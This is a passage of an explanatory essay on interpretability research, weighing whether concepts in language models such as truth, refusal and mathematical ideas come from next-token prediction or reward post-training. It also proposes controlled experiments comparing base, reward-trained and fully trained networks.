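| Rhymes and articles chosen ahead | 23 open models | nearly all tested before and after post-training |
| "Accountant" features | Qwen-3 | mainly post-trained |
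| Golden Gate Bridge, "opposite of small", "rabbit" | Claude | post-trained |

BLOOM, in which Wu and colleagues found similar representations for translations, is also a base model. The most striking examples, however, come from Claude.

In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, and it is hard to imagine doing so without some grasp of mathematical concepts. But the models that found these proofs had post-training by reward as well as training in prediction, so the proofs don't show that prediction alone taught them those concepts. Bau says that models came to write out intermediate steps through reinforcement learning, because they got more answers right that way. In mathematics a program can check a proof automatically, so a model can learn from millions of its own attempts without any further human text.

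Reward can also produce concepts without any text. Ma and Rui cite a study that found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. A concept inside a post-trained mathematical model could therefore have come from predicting text or from reward. Crediting reward alone would be as hasty as crediting prediction alone, because reward can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. A model that had learned nothing about mathematics from text would almost never produce a correct proof to reward.

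*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after post-training, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both versions, and interventions using the base model's direction also worked in the post-trained model. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed, and the base model's version transferred poorly. So these models apparently got their representation of truth from next-word prediction and much of their representation of refusal from post-training.

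Du and colleagues also copied representations of facts from the base model into the post-trained one, which almost always worked. Copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training evidently kept the old representations and added new ones. The statements they tested were simple, though, such as which country a city is in. The models also had not undergone the heavy reinforcement learning used to train systems that prove theorems, and that training could change a model far more.

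A full comparison would need four versions of one network:

| | No reward training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| **No pretraining** | untrained network | reward alone |
| **Pretraining** | base model | both |

Researchers could choose a concept that matters for proofs, such as whether one line follows from another, and look for it in all four models with the same probes and interventions. If the base model already has the feature, and removing it from the fully trained model ruins its proofs, then prediction supplied a concept that the proofs depend on. If the feature appears only after reward training, prediction was not enough. If it also appears in the network trained by reward alone, prediction was not necessary. For that network to learn, however, the task would have to be simple enough for it to succeed by chance at first.

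Reward training also exposes a model to more mathematics, so a fifth network should be trained on the same problems and successful proofs with ordinary next-token prediction. If it also develops the feature, the extra text may be the cause, not the reward. The web also now contains a great deal of writing by post-trained models, so a new base model could learn by prediction what an older model learned from reward. This problem largely doesn't affect the sentiment direction, because GPT-2 and the text used to train Pythia predate ChatGPT. The comparison for mathematics would need either text from before ChatGPT or a reliable way to filter model-written text out of newer data.
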